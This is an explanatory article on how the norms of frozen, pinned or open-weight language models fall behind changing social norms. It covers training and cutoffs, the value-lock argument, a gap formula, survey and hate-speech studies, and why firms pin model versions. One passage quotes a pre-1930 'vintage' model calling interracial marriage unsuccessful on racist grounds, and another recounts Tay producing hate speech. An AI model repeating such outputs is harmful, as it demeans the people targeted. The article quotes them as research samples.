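# Long-lived AI deployments and never-updated open-weight models: how their norms go out of date

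## What it means for a deployed model's norms to go out of date

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text during training and then produces text of its own. Once training ends, the model stays the same, and people use it, sometimes for years, to answer customers, sort job applications or summarise medical notes. Over those years, the people around it keep revising their norms, the shared rules about how to behave and how to speak of one another. Normative staleness is the gap between the norms a model expresses or applies and the current norms where people use it.

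### How a model learns, and when it stops

A language model is a large network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight, and training adjusts these numbers until the network does its task well. The weights store everything the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on smaller, selected datasets and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, often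 based on human ratings.

Developers usually state a training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the training data. The effective cutoff, the date that the model's knowledge or norms best match, is often earlier. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that estimates such dates from a model's answers, found two cutoffs for Cohere's Command A, February 2023 and April 2024, both earlier than the July 2024 cutoff Cohere states. Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help. Claude 3 Opus, for example, answered 2021, while its developer, Anthropic, gives August 2023.

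Using a model does not train it. The network computes each answer from its weights and leaves them unchanged. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel bases a research method on this fact, treating thousands of sessions with one model as separate experimental subjects because no session carries any memory of another. Chat products can give a different impression because the software around the model may store notes about a user and feed them back in as text, but this does not change the weights.

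Developers can update a model by collecting feedback, fine-tuning, and connecting the system to databases of recent facts, but somebody has to decide to do it. Any further training produces a new checkpoint, or saved set of weights, and leaves the old one unchanged. Models don't learn in use, with one recent exception. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes work by Jiajun Fan and colleagues on a model that adjusts its own weights, which they tested by damaging the model and having it repair the fault. Developers still normally train a model and then freeze it.

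### What exactly freezes

It helps to ask which part of a system is old, because the parts can have different dates.

The oldest part of a deployed model is usually its pretraining text, which spans many decades and points of view. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) calls the result a "chaotic blend of perspectives" with no commitment to any set of values. A base model therefore contains both old and new norms, roughly in the proportions in which people wrote them down.

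Developers also train behaviour into a model after it has learned from text. They give human judges guidelines, the judges rate answers by their own standards, and the model learns a settled way of responding. These choices reflect the year in which people made them, which may be well after most of the text was written. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) suggests that present-day judges may pull a model toward recent public opinion. It also offers a second possible cause, the large amount of recent text from phones and social media, and outsiders can't easily separate the two.

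The prompts and filters around a model can also go out of date. A company that builds a product will normally write standing instructions that go in ahead of every user's message, and may add a filter that blocks unwanted inputs or outputs. These are easy to change but also easy to forget. For example, Weidinger and colleagues (2021) note in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that "queer" was widely considered a slur before the people it described reclaimed it. A filter that still blocks the word enforces the earlier usage, even if the model is recent. According to *Hatevolution* (2025), fixed collections of hate-speech examples become unreliable as tests when the language of hate changes, so an outdated filter may still pass them.

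Operators often run an old model with a newly written prompt, which only partly fixes its outdated norms. The prompt covers the cases its writer thought of, and in all other cases the system relies on what it learned in training.

### Stale facts and stale norms

Suppose a company in 2026 still uses an assistant whose training text ends in 2019, and managers ask it for help with staff requests. If a manager asks how common remote work is, the assistant gives a figure from before the pandemic, which is factual staleness. If a manager asks for a reply to an employee who wants to work from home three days a week, the assistant drafts a letter that treats the request as a sign of weak commitment. This is normative staleness, and every sentence in the letter may be true. The example is adapted from *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* by Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), who point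 out that many industries now accept a practice they used to consider unprofessional, and that a model trained mainly on pre-COVID text could reinforce the older assumption. They did not test a model for this.

Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, make the same distinction within what they call temporal bias. They separate outdated information, such as old prices and former officeholders, from "obsolete social attitudes", such as gender roles that were common when the data was collected. But their worked example is factual: a chatbot trained in 2020 that still recommends shares in Zoom and Peloton in 2025. Facts make easier examples because they can be checked against a record. They are also easier to correct. Stanczak and colleagues note that researchers have extensively explored how to update a model's facts but have hardly explored how to update its values. Connecting the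 2019 assistant to a news archive would correct its figure for remote work but might not change the tone of the letter.

The model is the same in both halves of the example. It would have drafted much the same letter in 2019, when few managers would have been surprised by it. The workplace has changed since then, so a model can go out of date without developing a fault or being modified.

For the same reason, the gap need not always widen. Maghool and Ceravolo describe a growing gap between a fixed model and a changing world, which is fair for facts because events accumulate, but norms can reverse. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) cites several successor states of the Soviet Union that moved toward traditional values after the economic collapse of the early 1990s, and the traditionalist counter-movements that rising self-expression values provoked in a number of rich democracies.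 A frozen model could fall behind such a society and later match it again. Researchers have only begun to measure these changes in norms and how models represent them. *ChronoCulture* (2026) found that six models present changing cultures as largely static.

### Behind what?

People who call a model out of date may be comparing it with any of at least three different things.

One standard for judging whether a model's norms are out of date is measured public opinion. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* explicitly assumes that it is desirable for models to reflect what people think now. A major advantage of this standard is that surveys of opinion exist. By this standard, the remote-work letter is out of date in any industry where opinion has changed, though it may still be legally sound wherever employers remain free to refuse such requests.

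A model's norms can also be judged against the law or a professional code. Arbel had language models repeat three published studies of lay judgment, in nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, and found that the models, like ordinary people, considered hidden fees more enforceable than fair. If a legislature then made such fees void, a model that kept telling customers they must pay would be behind the law from the day the statute took effect, though its answer would still match what most of the public believes. Professional standards have changed in this way in medicine, where professional bodies have withdrawn race-based formulas that few patients ever had an opinion about. Lawyers have long known that common practice can differ from the required standard. Arbel quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1932 that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that common prudence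 is never strictly its measure.

The last standard is the best-justified moral view, regardless of who holds it. *Position* (2026) is subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", and it cites a report in which the survey network Afrobarometer calls Uganda a continental extreme in its rejection of people in same-sex relationships. A model that faithfully reproduced Ugandan survey answers would be current with opinion there, but anyone who thinks gay people are owed equal treatment would say it is morally behind. No survey or statute settles what this standard requires, so people who disagree about ethics will also disagree about which models are out of date. Being out of date in this sense also depends less on age, since the better-justified view may be the older one.

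That is why "newer" does not always mean "better". The simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) assume that society moves in a direction worth following, but the paper lists as a limitation that some shifts are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections. In such a case, an attachment to older preferences may protect people. A model frozen before a country turned against one of its minorities would be out of date by the polls, and perhaps by the law, but morally better than its replacement.

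Updating a model's norms quickly can also be dangerous. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up language from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and the company took it down after it soon began producing hate speech and denying the Holocaust. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) accepts that AI systems will have to follow changing norms, but proposes that a system could learn a new norm and leave it inactive until it has passed stress tests and safety checks. Such a system would deliberately stay somewhat out of date during testing.

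### The value lock argument

The worry about outdated norms traces fairly clearly to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It has a short section on what it calls "value-lock", the risk that technology built on language models "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings".

Social movements challenge the dominant way of describing events, and in doing so produce new norms and new words. A model can learn these only from text, which covers movements unevenly. A movement that gets little press may not appear in the data, and news outlets tend to overlook peaceful protest in favour of dramatic or violent events. Even when new ways of speaking do appear, the volume of older text can outweigh them, particularly if nobody keeps adding to the collection. Full retraining would help, but Bender and colleagues judged it too expensive for even large corporations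 to do often enough. Fine-tuning might be cheaper, but it would need carefully chosen data and some way of checking that the model had adopted the new framing.

Bender and colleagues' evidence concerns the first of these steps. They cite a study of Wikipedia which found that as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, editors covered police shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and also created and revised articles about earlier incidents. This is good support for the claim that a movement can change the kind of text models learn from, including text about the past. But they do not measure how far any model lagged behind that change. They do not compare a model's outputs with the norms of two different dates or give a rate at which a gap opens. They also assume that older norms are less inclusive, which is a moral judgment as much as a historical one. Their discussion of #MeToo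 complicates the idea of a single current norm. They note that men and women differ significantly in what they count as sexual harassment, so any definition that a developer writes into software will agree with some people and not with others.

Weidinger and colleagues took up the argument in the same year and stressed that a locked model might also hold back the change in norms itself. If software keeps calling every doctor "he", it becomes a little harder for people to establish another usage. They also cited Lazaridou and colleagues, who found that language models did worse on text from after their training period. Making the models larger did not fix this, but training them on newer data did improve their predictions. These tests measured how well a model predicts words, and a model might keep up with vocabulary but miss the change in attitudes, or the reverse.

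Stanczak and colleagues offer a more recent and broader version of the idea. They describe norms as "dynamic equilibria" that people keep renegotiating through daily contact, so no specification written in advance could be complete. They compare training to a contract whose drafters cannot foresee every case.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind modeled this problem mathematically. Each simulated person has certain values and a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of them. Society's norms drift and sometimes jump. Because the estimate is based on the person's past, an influential assistant pulls its user back toward earlier values. The more strongly it pulls and the more slowly it updates, the longer the user takes to adapt. Users can also fall into a "trust trap", in which they rely on an assistant because it agrees with them, and the two can keep agreeing while both fall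 behind everyone else. If society's norms in turn depend on what users value, the whole society adapts more slowly. Much of the problem goes away if the assistant's influence weakens after a sudden change and its estimate updates faster.

These results come from mathematical models in which the assistants never stop learning about their users. A checkpoint that nobody updates is a more extreme case than any they describe, though it may also influence a user less because it has no record of that person to draw on.

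One premise from 2021 has weakened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers now keep large models current through continual fine-tuning and links to recent data, without repeating all of pretraining. This makes value lock less of a threat for models that a developer still maintains, but no less of one for copies that stay in service without maintenance.

### Four ways a model stays in use

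Such copies stay in use for different reasons. A business that reaches a model through a provider's interface can pin its software to a snapshot, a dated version that doesn't change. The alternative is to call an alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. In medicine and other regulated fields, the rules may make updates difficult. An approved product may contain a locked algorithm, which gives the same output for the same input until someone deliberately changes it, and that change can require new tests and a new approval.

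A manufacturer can also build a model into a phone or a car, where it stays until a software update replaces it or the owner gets rid of the device. Finally, anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it as long as the hardware lasts. The developer can't switch off downloaded copies the way a provider can switch off a pinned snapshot.

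## How the gap between a frozen model and current norms grows

How far a frozen model falls behind depends on how old its norms were at launch, how long people go on using it, and what the norm does in the meantime. A simple formula shows how these fit together. Let *n(t)* be the share of people who hold some norm at time *t*, such as the share of managers who see nothing wrong with working from home three days a week. Let *a* be the date whose norms the model matches. The gap at time *t* is

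|*n(t)* − *n(a)*|

which is the distance between the two shares in percentage points, whichever of them is larger. For a frozen model *a* stays fixed, and only *n(t)* moves. A developer could shift *a* by training the model further. But *LLMLagBench* describes major updates of this kind as rare, because they can be impractical for large models and because new data can damage what a model learned before.

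People use many models at once, and the gap for all of them together is the average gap, weighted by use:

*G(t)* = Σ *wᵢ* |*n(t)* − *n(aᵢ)*|

Here *wᵢ* is model *i*'s share of all use, and *aᵢ* is the date whose norms it matches. An old model that almost nobody uses adds almost nothing to the total. Gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. If one model is ten points too permissive and another ten points too strict, the average gap is ten points, even though their pooled answers would appear to match current norms.

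### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that support for a norm rises by 2 points a year and that every model launches 5 years behind current norms, so its gap on launch day is 10 points. If a provider replaces its hosted model every 18 months, the model it serves is 9 months old on average, which puts it 5.75 years behind, with a gap of 11.5 points. A model frozen at launch and still in use 6 years later is 11 years behind, with a gap of 22 points. If frozen models account for a fifth of all use and hosted ones for the rest, the average gap across all use is 13.6 points.

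When the norm changes at a steady rate, the gap equals the yearly change multiplied by the sum of the lag at launch and the time in service. Of the hosted model's 11.5-point gap, 10 points were present at launch. Even if the provider replaced the model every month, the gap would still be just over 10 points. Frequent replacement stops the gap from growing, but only a model that starts with newer norms can bring it much below its launch value.

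Now suppose 50% of people hold the norm on launch day, but support peaks four years later and then falls by 2 points a year. The frozen model always matches 40%, the level five years before its launch. The last column of the table assumes many hosted models with staggered replacement dates, so their ages are spread evenly between 0 and 18 months.

| Years after launch | People who hold the norm | Gap of the frozen model | Average gap of the hosted models |
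|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 points | 11.5 points |
| 4 | 58% | 18 points | 11.5 points |
| 8 | 50% | 10 points | 4.5 points |
| 13 | 40% | 0 points | 11.5 points |

By year 8 the frozen model's gap is back to its launch value, so the gap need not keep growing as the model ages. By year 13 the frozen model matches current opinion exactly, while the regularly replaced models still reflect opinions from five or six years earlier and are 11.5 points off. After that, the frozen model's gap grows again in the opposite direction.

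Norms can also change abruptly. If a scandal or a court ruling raises support by 20 points within a month, a model that was already behind falls another 20 points behind, whether it is one year old or six. The gap may then barely change for years. A model's age is therefore a poor guide to its staleness unless we also know how the norm changed after date *a*.

The formula assumes that a model's norms match those of some real date, and that the same date fits all of them. These assumptions may not hold for real models.

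### How far behind a model starts

The 5-year lag at launch was also an assumption. The closest measurements are for text that records facts, from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) in *Dated Data*, which introduced the idea of an effective cutoff. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various models predicted each version. A model predicts text best when its training data included that text or something very similar, so its effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicts best.

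Three of the models were trained only on a collection called the Pile, and all three best matched the Wikipedia of March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. The training data for RedPajamas, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019, nearly four years earlier.

The training data was public, so Cheng and colleagues could search it for the cause. A web crawl from 2023 picks up whatever is online in 2023, including pages that nobody has updated for years and old copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the RedPajamas data were versions from before 2023. The software developers use to remove duplicates missed many of these copies because of small differences in details such as spacing or citation numbers. The Pile models largely avoided the problem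 because the Pile's makers had deliberately given its Wikipedia copy triple weight. A version of one of those models trained without the extra copies matched an earlier date.

These models are now old, and developers may since have learned to favour recent text. Still, the study shows that a model can start out years behind the newest text in its training data, and that one model can have several effective cutoffs. For *New York Times* articles, the models that Cheng and colleagues could test did match their stated cutoff dates, probably because a newspaper article normally has only one version.

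The lag could be longer or shorter for norms than for facts. People update encyclopedia articles when facts change, but nobody revises a forum thread from 2009 when attitudes change, and each new crawl can collect the thread again. Post-training with present-day raters, however, should make *a* more recent. Only a comparison with surveys of people's values can show the net effect.

### Where current models place 40 countries

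The most thorough comparison of this kind is *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, which Yalda Daryani, Miranda Bogen and Madeleine Daepp published in September 2026. They used the World Values Survey, which repeats many of its questions around the world in successive waves. They chose 40 countries that had taken part in at least three of waves 4 to 7, whose fieldwork ran from about 1999 to 2023. They placed each country on a map with two axes, using ten indicators such as the importance of God, trust in other people, and whether abortion and homosexuality are ever justifiable. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival", a concern with economic and physical security, to "self-expression", which includes tolerance, gender equality and political participation.

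They then asked Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate how adults in each country would answer the same questions. They asked each question ten times and averaged the estimates. Every prompt named the country, and some also named the year of a survey.

When only the country was named, all four models came fairly close to the latest survey, with average errors of 0.15 to 0.24 units on a map where the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. To date the answers, Daryani and colleagues matched each one to the closest survey wave, leaving out four countries that had barely changed. The average lag behind the latest survey was 4.5 to 7.0 years.

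| Model | Average lag behind the latest survey | Countries where the latest survey fits best | Share of real change captured | Reversals reproduced, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 56% | 56% | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 58% | 68% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 42% | 58% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 36% | 45% | 1 |

These averages probably overstate the lag. The comparison ends with each country's latest survey, so an error in a model's answer can make it look behind but never ahead. Picking one of each country's surveys at random would produce an average lag of about 1.2 waves, compared with 0.67 to 0.97 for the four models. The models' answers weren't random, though, since averaged over all the countries, every model fitted the latest wave best and the fit got steadily worse for older waves.

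Claude, Gemini and GPT also placed countries slightly too close to the traditional end of the first axis. Most countries have been moving away from that end, so these models seem to lag behind. Claude, GPT and Qwen placed countries too far toward self-expression on the second axis. Most countries have been moving in that direction, so there the models seem to be ahead. Claude and GPT made both errors, so they look behind on religion and authority but ahead on tolerance, and no single date *a* describes them.

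The researchers used the prompts that named a year to measure how much of each country's change the models captured. They compared the distance between the country's first and last surveyed positions with the distance between a model's answers for the same two years. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model answer covered only 45% to 68% of the real distance. In the four countries that had hardly changed, all four models showed more movement than the surveys did.

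The models had even more trouble with reversals. India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe had each clearly turned back at some point, which gives 24 cases across the four models. The model's answers turned sharply at the right wave in seven cases, and also covered at least half the real distance in only four of those. Claude's answers for Zimbabwe turned at the right time and by almost the right angle, but covered only 19% of the distance. A model that tends to continue a country's earlier trend will be least reliable where a norm has reversed.

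Putting the current date in a stale model's instructions may not bring its norms up to date. In the study, naming the year of the latest survey, instead of no year, brought none of the models reliably closer to that survey's results. Daryani and colleagues point out that the weights may still contain the information, but simply mentioning the year doesn't bring it out.

The survey's latest fieldwork dates from 2017 in the United States and 2023 in India, while the models date from 2026. If American values have changed since 2017, a model that matched the 2017 survey perfectly would have a measured lag of zero and still be nine years out of date. The method also can't measure whether a model has learned values newer than the survey, so a model that had picked up the American values of 2024 would look no more current than one that stopped at 2017.

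A more basic limit is that describing a country's values is different from applying norms in one's own answers. Each model's task was to estimate how a population would respond. A model could correctly estimate how many people in Japan think homosexuality is justifiable and still draft a letter that treats a gay applicant as a problem when a Japanese employer asks for help. A model could also describe the country badly and still write an acceptable letter.

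### Hate speech from 2017 to 2022

Classifying posts as hateful comes closer to applying a norm, because the model has to decide for itself what counts as hateful. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura et al., 2025) tested 20 models on English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 that human annotators had labelled. It gave each model a score from 0 to 1 for each year, combining how many of the hateful posts the model caught with how many of the posts it flagged were hateful. Most models' scores fell over the period. GPT-4o, the best of the 20 overall, fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 0.68 to 0.53.

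Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely too much on older meanings, for which the training data contains more evidence. Their example is "gammon", a British word for ham that became an insult in political arguments. This explanation fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that old text outweighs new. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it covered the period of the posts on which the model's score fell.

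But the fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of posts that were hateful also fell, from about half in 2017 to about 30% in 2022. These shares can be inferred from the scores of one of the 20 models, FLAN-T5-small, which never correctly identified a hateful post and evidently labelled almost everything harmless. When hateful posts are rarer, a larger share of the posts a model flags as hateful are harmless, so its score on hateful posts falls even if its error rates stay the same. Based on the published scores, this effect alone would have lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.76 to about 0.63, which is most of the drop.

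A second experiment avoids the problem by comparing pairs of sentences. The researchers took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recently coined term, such as "doomscrolling", without changing the meaning, so a model's label should stay the same. Six of the 20 models changed their label more than 10% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 15% of cases and GPT-4o in 9%. Four models never changed a label, mostly because they gave every sentence the same one. This is better evidence that new vocabulary can disturb a model's judgment, though the experiment tests the effect of new words more than that of new attitudes.

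Standard hate-speech tests, which use a fixed set of examples, did not reliably identify the models that coped best with change. The researchers compared the models' rankings on four such tests with their rankings in the two experiments. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and with so few models, none differed reliably from zero.

*Hatevolution* varied the age of the posts but not the age of the models. Its results show that some material is harder for a model than other material, but not what happens to one model over years of use.

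### The same questions for old and new models

Researchers could measure normative staleness directly by following one deployed model for years and comparing its answers to moral questions with new surveys of the public. No study appears to have done this. A frozen checkpoint keeps giving the same range of answers to the same questions, so researchers would need to question it thoroughly only once and could then compare the results with each new survey. They could also do this retrospectively, by comparing an open-weight model from several years ago with surveys conducted since its release.

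Somebody has to record the answers of a model behind a provider's interface while it is still available. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3, run between June and October 2021. The researchers asked it to summarise texts from different cultures and found that it sometimes changed the values in them. In one case it presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. That version no longer exists, so nobody can test it again. It also changed during the tests, and in July 2021 the researchers noticed that its answers had become markedly better.

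Some studies ask models of different ages the same questions. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behaviour was in short scenarios that psychologists had written for people, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. The OpenAI models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.5, and the Anthropic models from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) goes back further, to GPT-2 from 2019, and compares models' moral judgments with survey answers country by country. Some later models that had been through post-training, such as one of Google's Gemma models, agreed fairly well with the surveys. But some large versions of Meta's Llama showed no agreement or a negative correlation, so newer and larger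 models weren't always closer to public opinion.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of time. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.5 differ in size, training data and post-training as well as date, and any of these could change a moral rating. A clean test needs models that differ only in the date their training text ends.

### Models that know only the past

Researchers have begun to build models trained only on text from before a chosen historical date, mostly for purposes other than studying how norms go out of date. These are extreme cases of frozen models, with a gap of about a century instead of a few years. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call them "vintage" language models in *Introducing talkie*. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-1930 English text.

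*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared talkie with GPT-5.5 on 12 moral questions. The researchers took the questions from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and turned each into an unfinished sentence. For instance, a 1936 poll question about married women who earn money became a sentence about a married woman who takes a paying job when her husband can support the household. Each model completed the sentences with a judgment and a reason. The two models gave opposite judgments on ten of the 12 questions. Talkie's completion on interracial marriage called it "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences are hostile to harmony.

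Ten out of 12 is not an estimate of how much morality has changed since 1930, because Yakura and colleagues looked for contested questions. For the General Social Survey, they began with those on which opinion had moved the most. They also restricted GPT-5.5 to two possible verdicts, because in 94 of 300 trial answers it had commented on the question without taking a position.

It is also unclear whose norms talkie expresses. Yakura and colleagues compared its answers to the eight Gallup questions with the oldest poll available for each, and talkie agreed with the majority of the public on only five. The polls date from 1936 or later, so opinion may have shifted after talkie's pre-1930 texts were written. But the people who published before 1930 were also more educated and better connected than the public as a whole. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models can speak for a past period,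 makes the general point that a model of old texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. Similarly, even a recent model trained only on text from one year would match what people published that year, which may differ from what most people thought.

Other projects use older text. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a model trained on literature, parliamentary records and periodicals from 1800 to 1875, and reports that the model preserves the prejudices of the time about empire and gender. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to keep modern influences out of post-training too, by limiting the example answers to words from their historical documents.

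A strict historical cutoff also allows a clean test. The talkie release includes a second model of the same design trained on present-day web text, which would be a much fairer comparison than GPT-5.5. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on pre-1918 Polish text, lists several series of models with progressively later cutoffs. ChronoGPT has a checkpoint for every year from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT has 12 small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. Economists and computer scientists built both to test forecasts with a model whose training data doesn't include the outcome. Asking each checkpoint in such a series the questions from a long-running survey would show which year's opinion it matches, and so how far *a* lies behind the cutoff. The result would cover only pretraining, not the later influence of people who rate answers.

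## Version pinning in business software

Most businesses that use a language model do so through a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their software sends text to the provider, whose computers run the model and return an answer. Every request names a model, and the name determines whether the software stays with one set of weights or moves to new ones when the provider releases them.

### What goes into one request

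A hypothetical company has an assistant that answers managers' questions about staff. When a manager asks for help with an employee's parental leave, the company's software puts the question inside a longer request.

The request names either a snapshot or an alias. Google Cloud offers aliases that always point to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's list of changes, records that "gemini-flash-latest" began pointing to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026. Software that used this alias got a different model without any change to its code.

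Customers can easily confuse aliases with fixed snapshots. On Anthropic's interface, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says customers commonly assume that names like "claude-sonnet-4-6" follow the newest version, so some companies have probably pinned a model without meaning to. On Microsoft's cloud service, the customer chooses a setting. The software can upgrade within two weeks of a new default version, upgrade only when the current version retires, or never upgrade and stop working on the retirement date. In *Version update*, a Microsoft employee replying to Gusain (2024) said the automatic upgrade was the default. A customer who does nothing may therefore move to new models on Microsoft's service but stay with an old one on Anthropic's.

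The system prompt comes after the name and contains the company's standing instructions, often with a few example answers for the assistant to imitate. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on monitoring data from more than a thousand of its customers, found that system prompts made up 69% of the text their software sent to models. When the model replies, a parser (ordinary code that expects a certain format) picks out the parts the software needs, and filters may block some replies. The company may also keep a test suite, a set of stored questions with approved answers or scoring rules, which it runs before changing anything.

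Pinning freezes only the weights. The prompt, examples, parser and tests belong to the company and stay the same until somebody edits them, whichever model the company uses. The provider can still change the software around the weights. Anthropic lists the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next word from the probabilities the model computes. It says changes to these occasionally produce minor differences in a pinned model's behaviour. Safety classifiers screen inputs and outputs, so a provider could use them to apply a newer norm to an old model, at least where the norm concerns what the model should refuse.

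### Why firms pin

AI providers recommend version pinning. Anthropic's *Models overview* told customers in 2025 that model aliases moved to new snapshots, typically within a week of release, and that production software should name a specific version. OpenAI's *API Overview* advises customers to pin versions and run their own tests because behaviour changes between snapshots. When OpenAI updated its "chat-latest" alias on 24 November 2026, its *Changelog* recommended the GPT-6.2 models for business use instead.

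Pinning makes results easier to reproduce, although even a pinned model can word its answer differently each time. It also helps with audits. If an employee complains about advice from last March, the company can identify the model that produced it from a log that names a snapshot, but not from one that names an alias, which records only what the company requested. A company may also have promised a client by contract to approve any change of model first. Changing models also means repeating much of the validation work.

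*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells customer service software, replaced a language model. Verint has over a dozen products built on such models and has had to replace the models roughly every 12 months. The system in the case study handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, mostly for call-centre staff, and ran on Claude 3 Haiku. Better models were available, but candidates first had to pass an internal check for bias, privacy, licensing and cost. Verint then rejected two OpenAI models because they couldn't reliably produce the format that the parser needed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was too slow. Three assessors together graded 146 answers by hand to find out how far they could trust automatic scoring. Verint eventually replaced Claude 3 Haiku with two models, both more accurate than the original.

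Switching to a newer model can also require rewriting prompts. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how a company that sells business search software did this. It quotes OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, which warns that older prompts may not work immediately because the model follows instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated rules. At Verint, however, the old prompt worked about as well on a new model as the rewritten versions did.

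Other companies stay with a model mainly because nobody has a reason to change it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied thousands of changes in public code that moved software off withdrawn models. In 94% of them, developers had to edit the program itself, not just a settings file. Price can also discourage upgrades. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) notes that older models get cheaper after a new release, which gives customers a reason to switch to an older one.

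### How much business use is on older models

In Datadog's data for March 2026, the most common model in customers' requests was still GPT-4o, released in May 2024. About 22% of the organisations used it, similar to the share using the much newer GPT-5.4. Datadog concludes that companies add new models quickly but are slow to drop old ones.

Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* and found that OpenAI's customers often kept early models because the models "work well enough". Only 46% of those customers regularly used GPT-5.2, while 75% of Anthropic's customers used Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its recent models at the time. The investment firm that ran the survey owns a stake in OpenAI, though this finding is unfavorable to OpenAI.

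Traffic through Vercel, a company that passes requests on to many providers, suggests faster switching. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, which covers more than 200,000 teams up to April 2026, shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over most of the Sonnet family's traffic within its first full month, although earlier versions remained available. Vercel's customers can change models by editing a setting, which probably makes them quicker to switch than most. Some still use older models, though. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* show that between August and November 2026, 10.2% of teams used Claude Haiku 4.5, a snapshot from October 2025, compared with 15.4% for its successor, Haiku 5.5.

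Datadog's figures count a company as a user of GPT-4o whether it sends ten requests or ten million, while Vercel's traffic figures measure the amount of text, so a few heavy users can dominate Vercel's figures. Neither Datadog nor Vercel reports how many requests named a pinned snapshot, so the shares of use *wᵢ* needed to compute an average gap for business software are still unknown, though old models clearly account for more than a trace of that use.

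### What changes when the version changes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of what an update can do, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran correctly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 public opinion poll questions in March and 22.1% in June. When asked about America's future importance in the world, for instance, the June snapshot replied that it had no personal opinions.

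Some headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical essay on an early version of the study, argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost capability, since fine-tuning can suppress an ability the model still has. The early version had tested only prime numbers. When the critics tried composite numbers, the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was checking whether the number was prime. The critics also objected that the coding test failed programs for having extra text around them.

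The figures above come from Chen and colleagues' expanded version, which uses equal numbers of primes and composites. GPT-4's score still fell, and the June snapshot no longer wrote out its reasoning when asked to. The programming results support the critics. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in the earlier snapshot to 70% in the June one, so the June snapshot wrote better code but did not follow the instruction to return only code.

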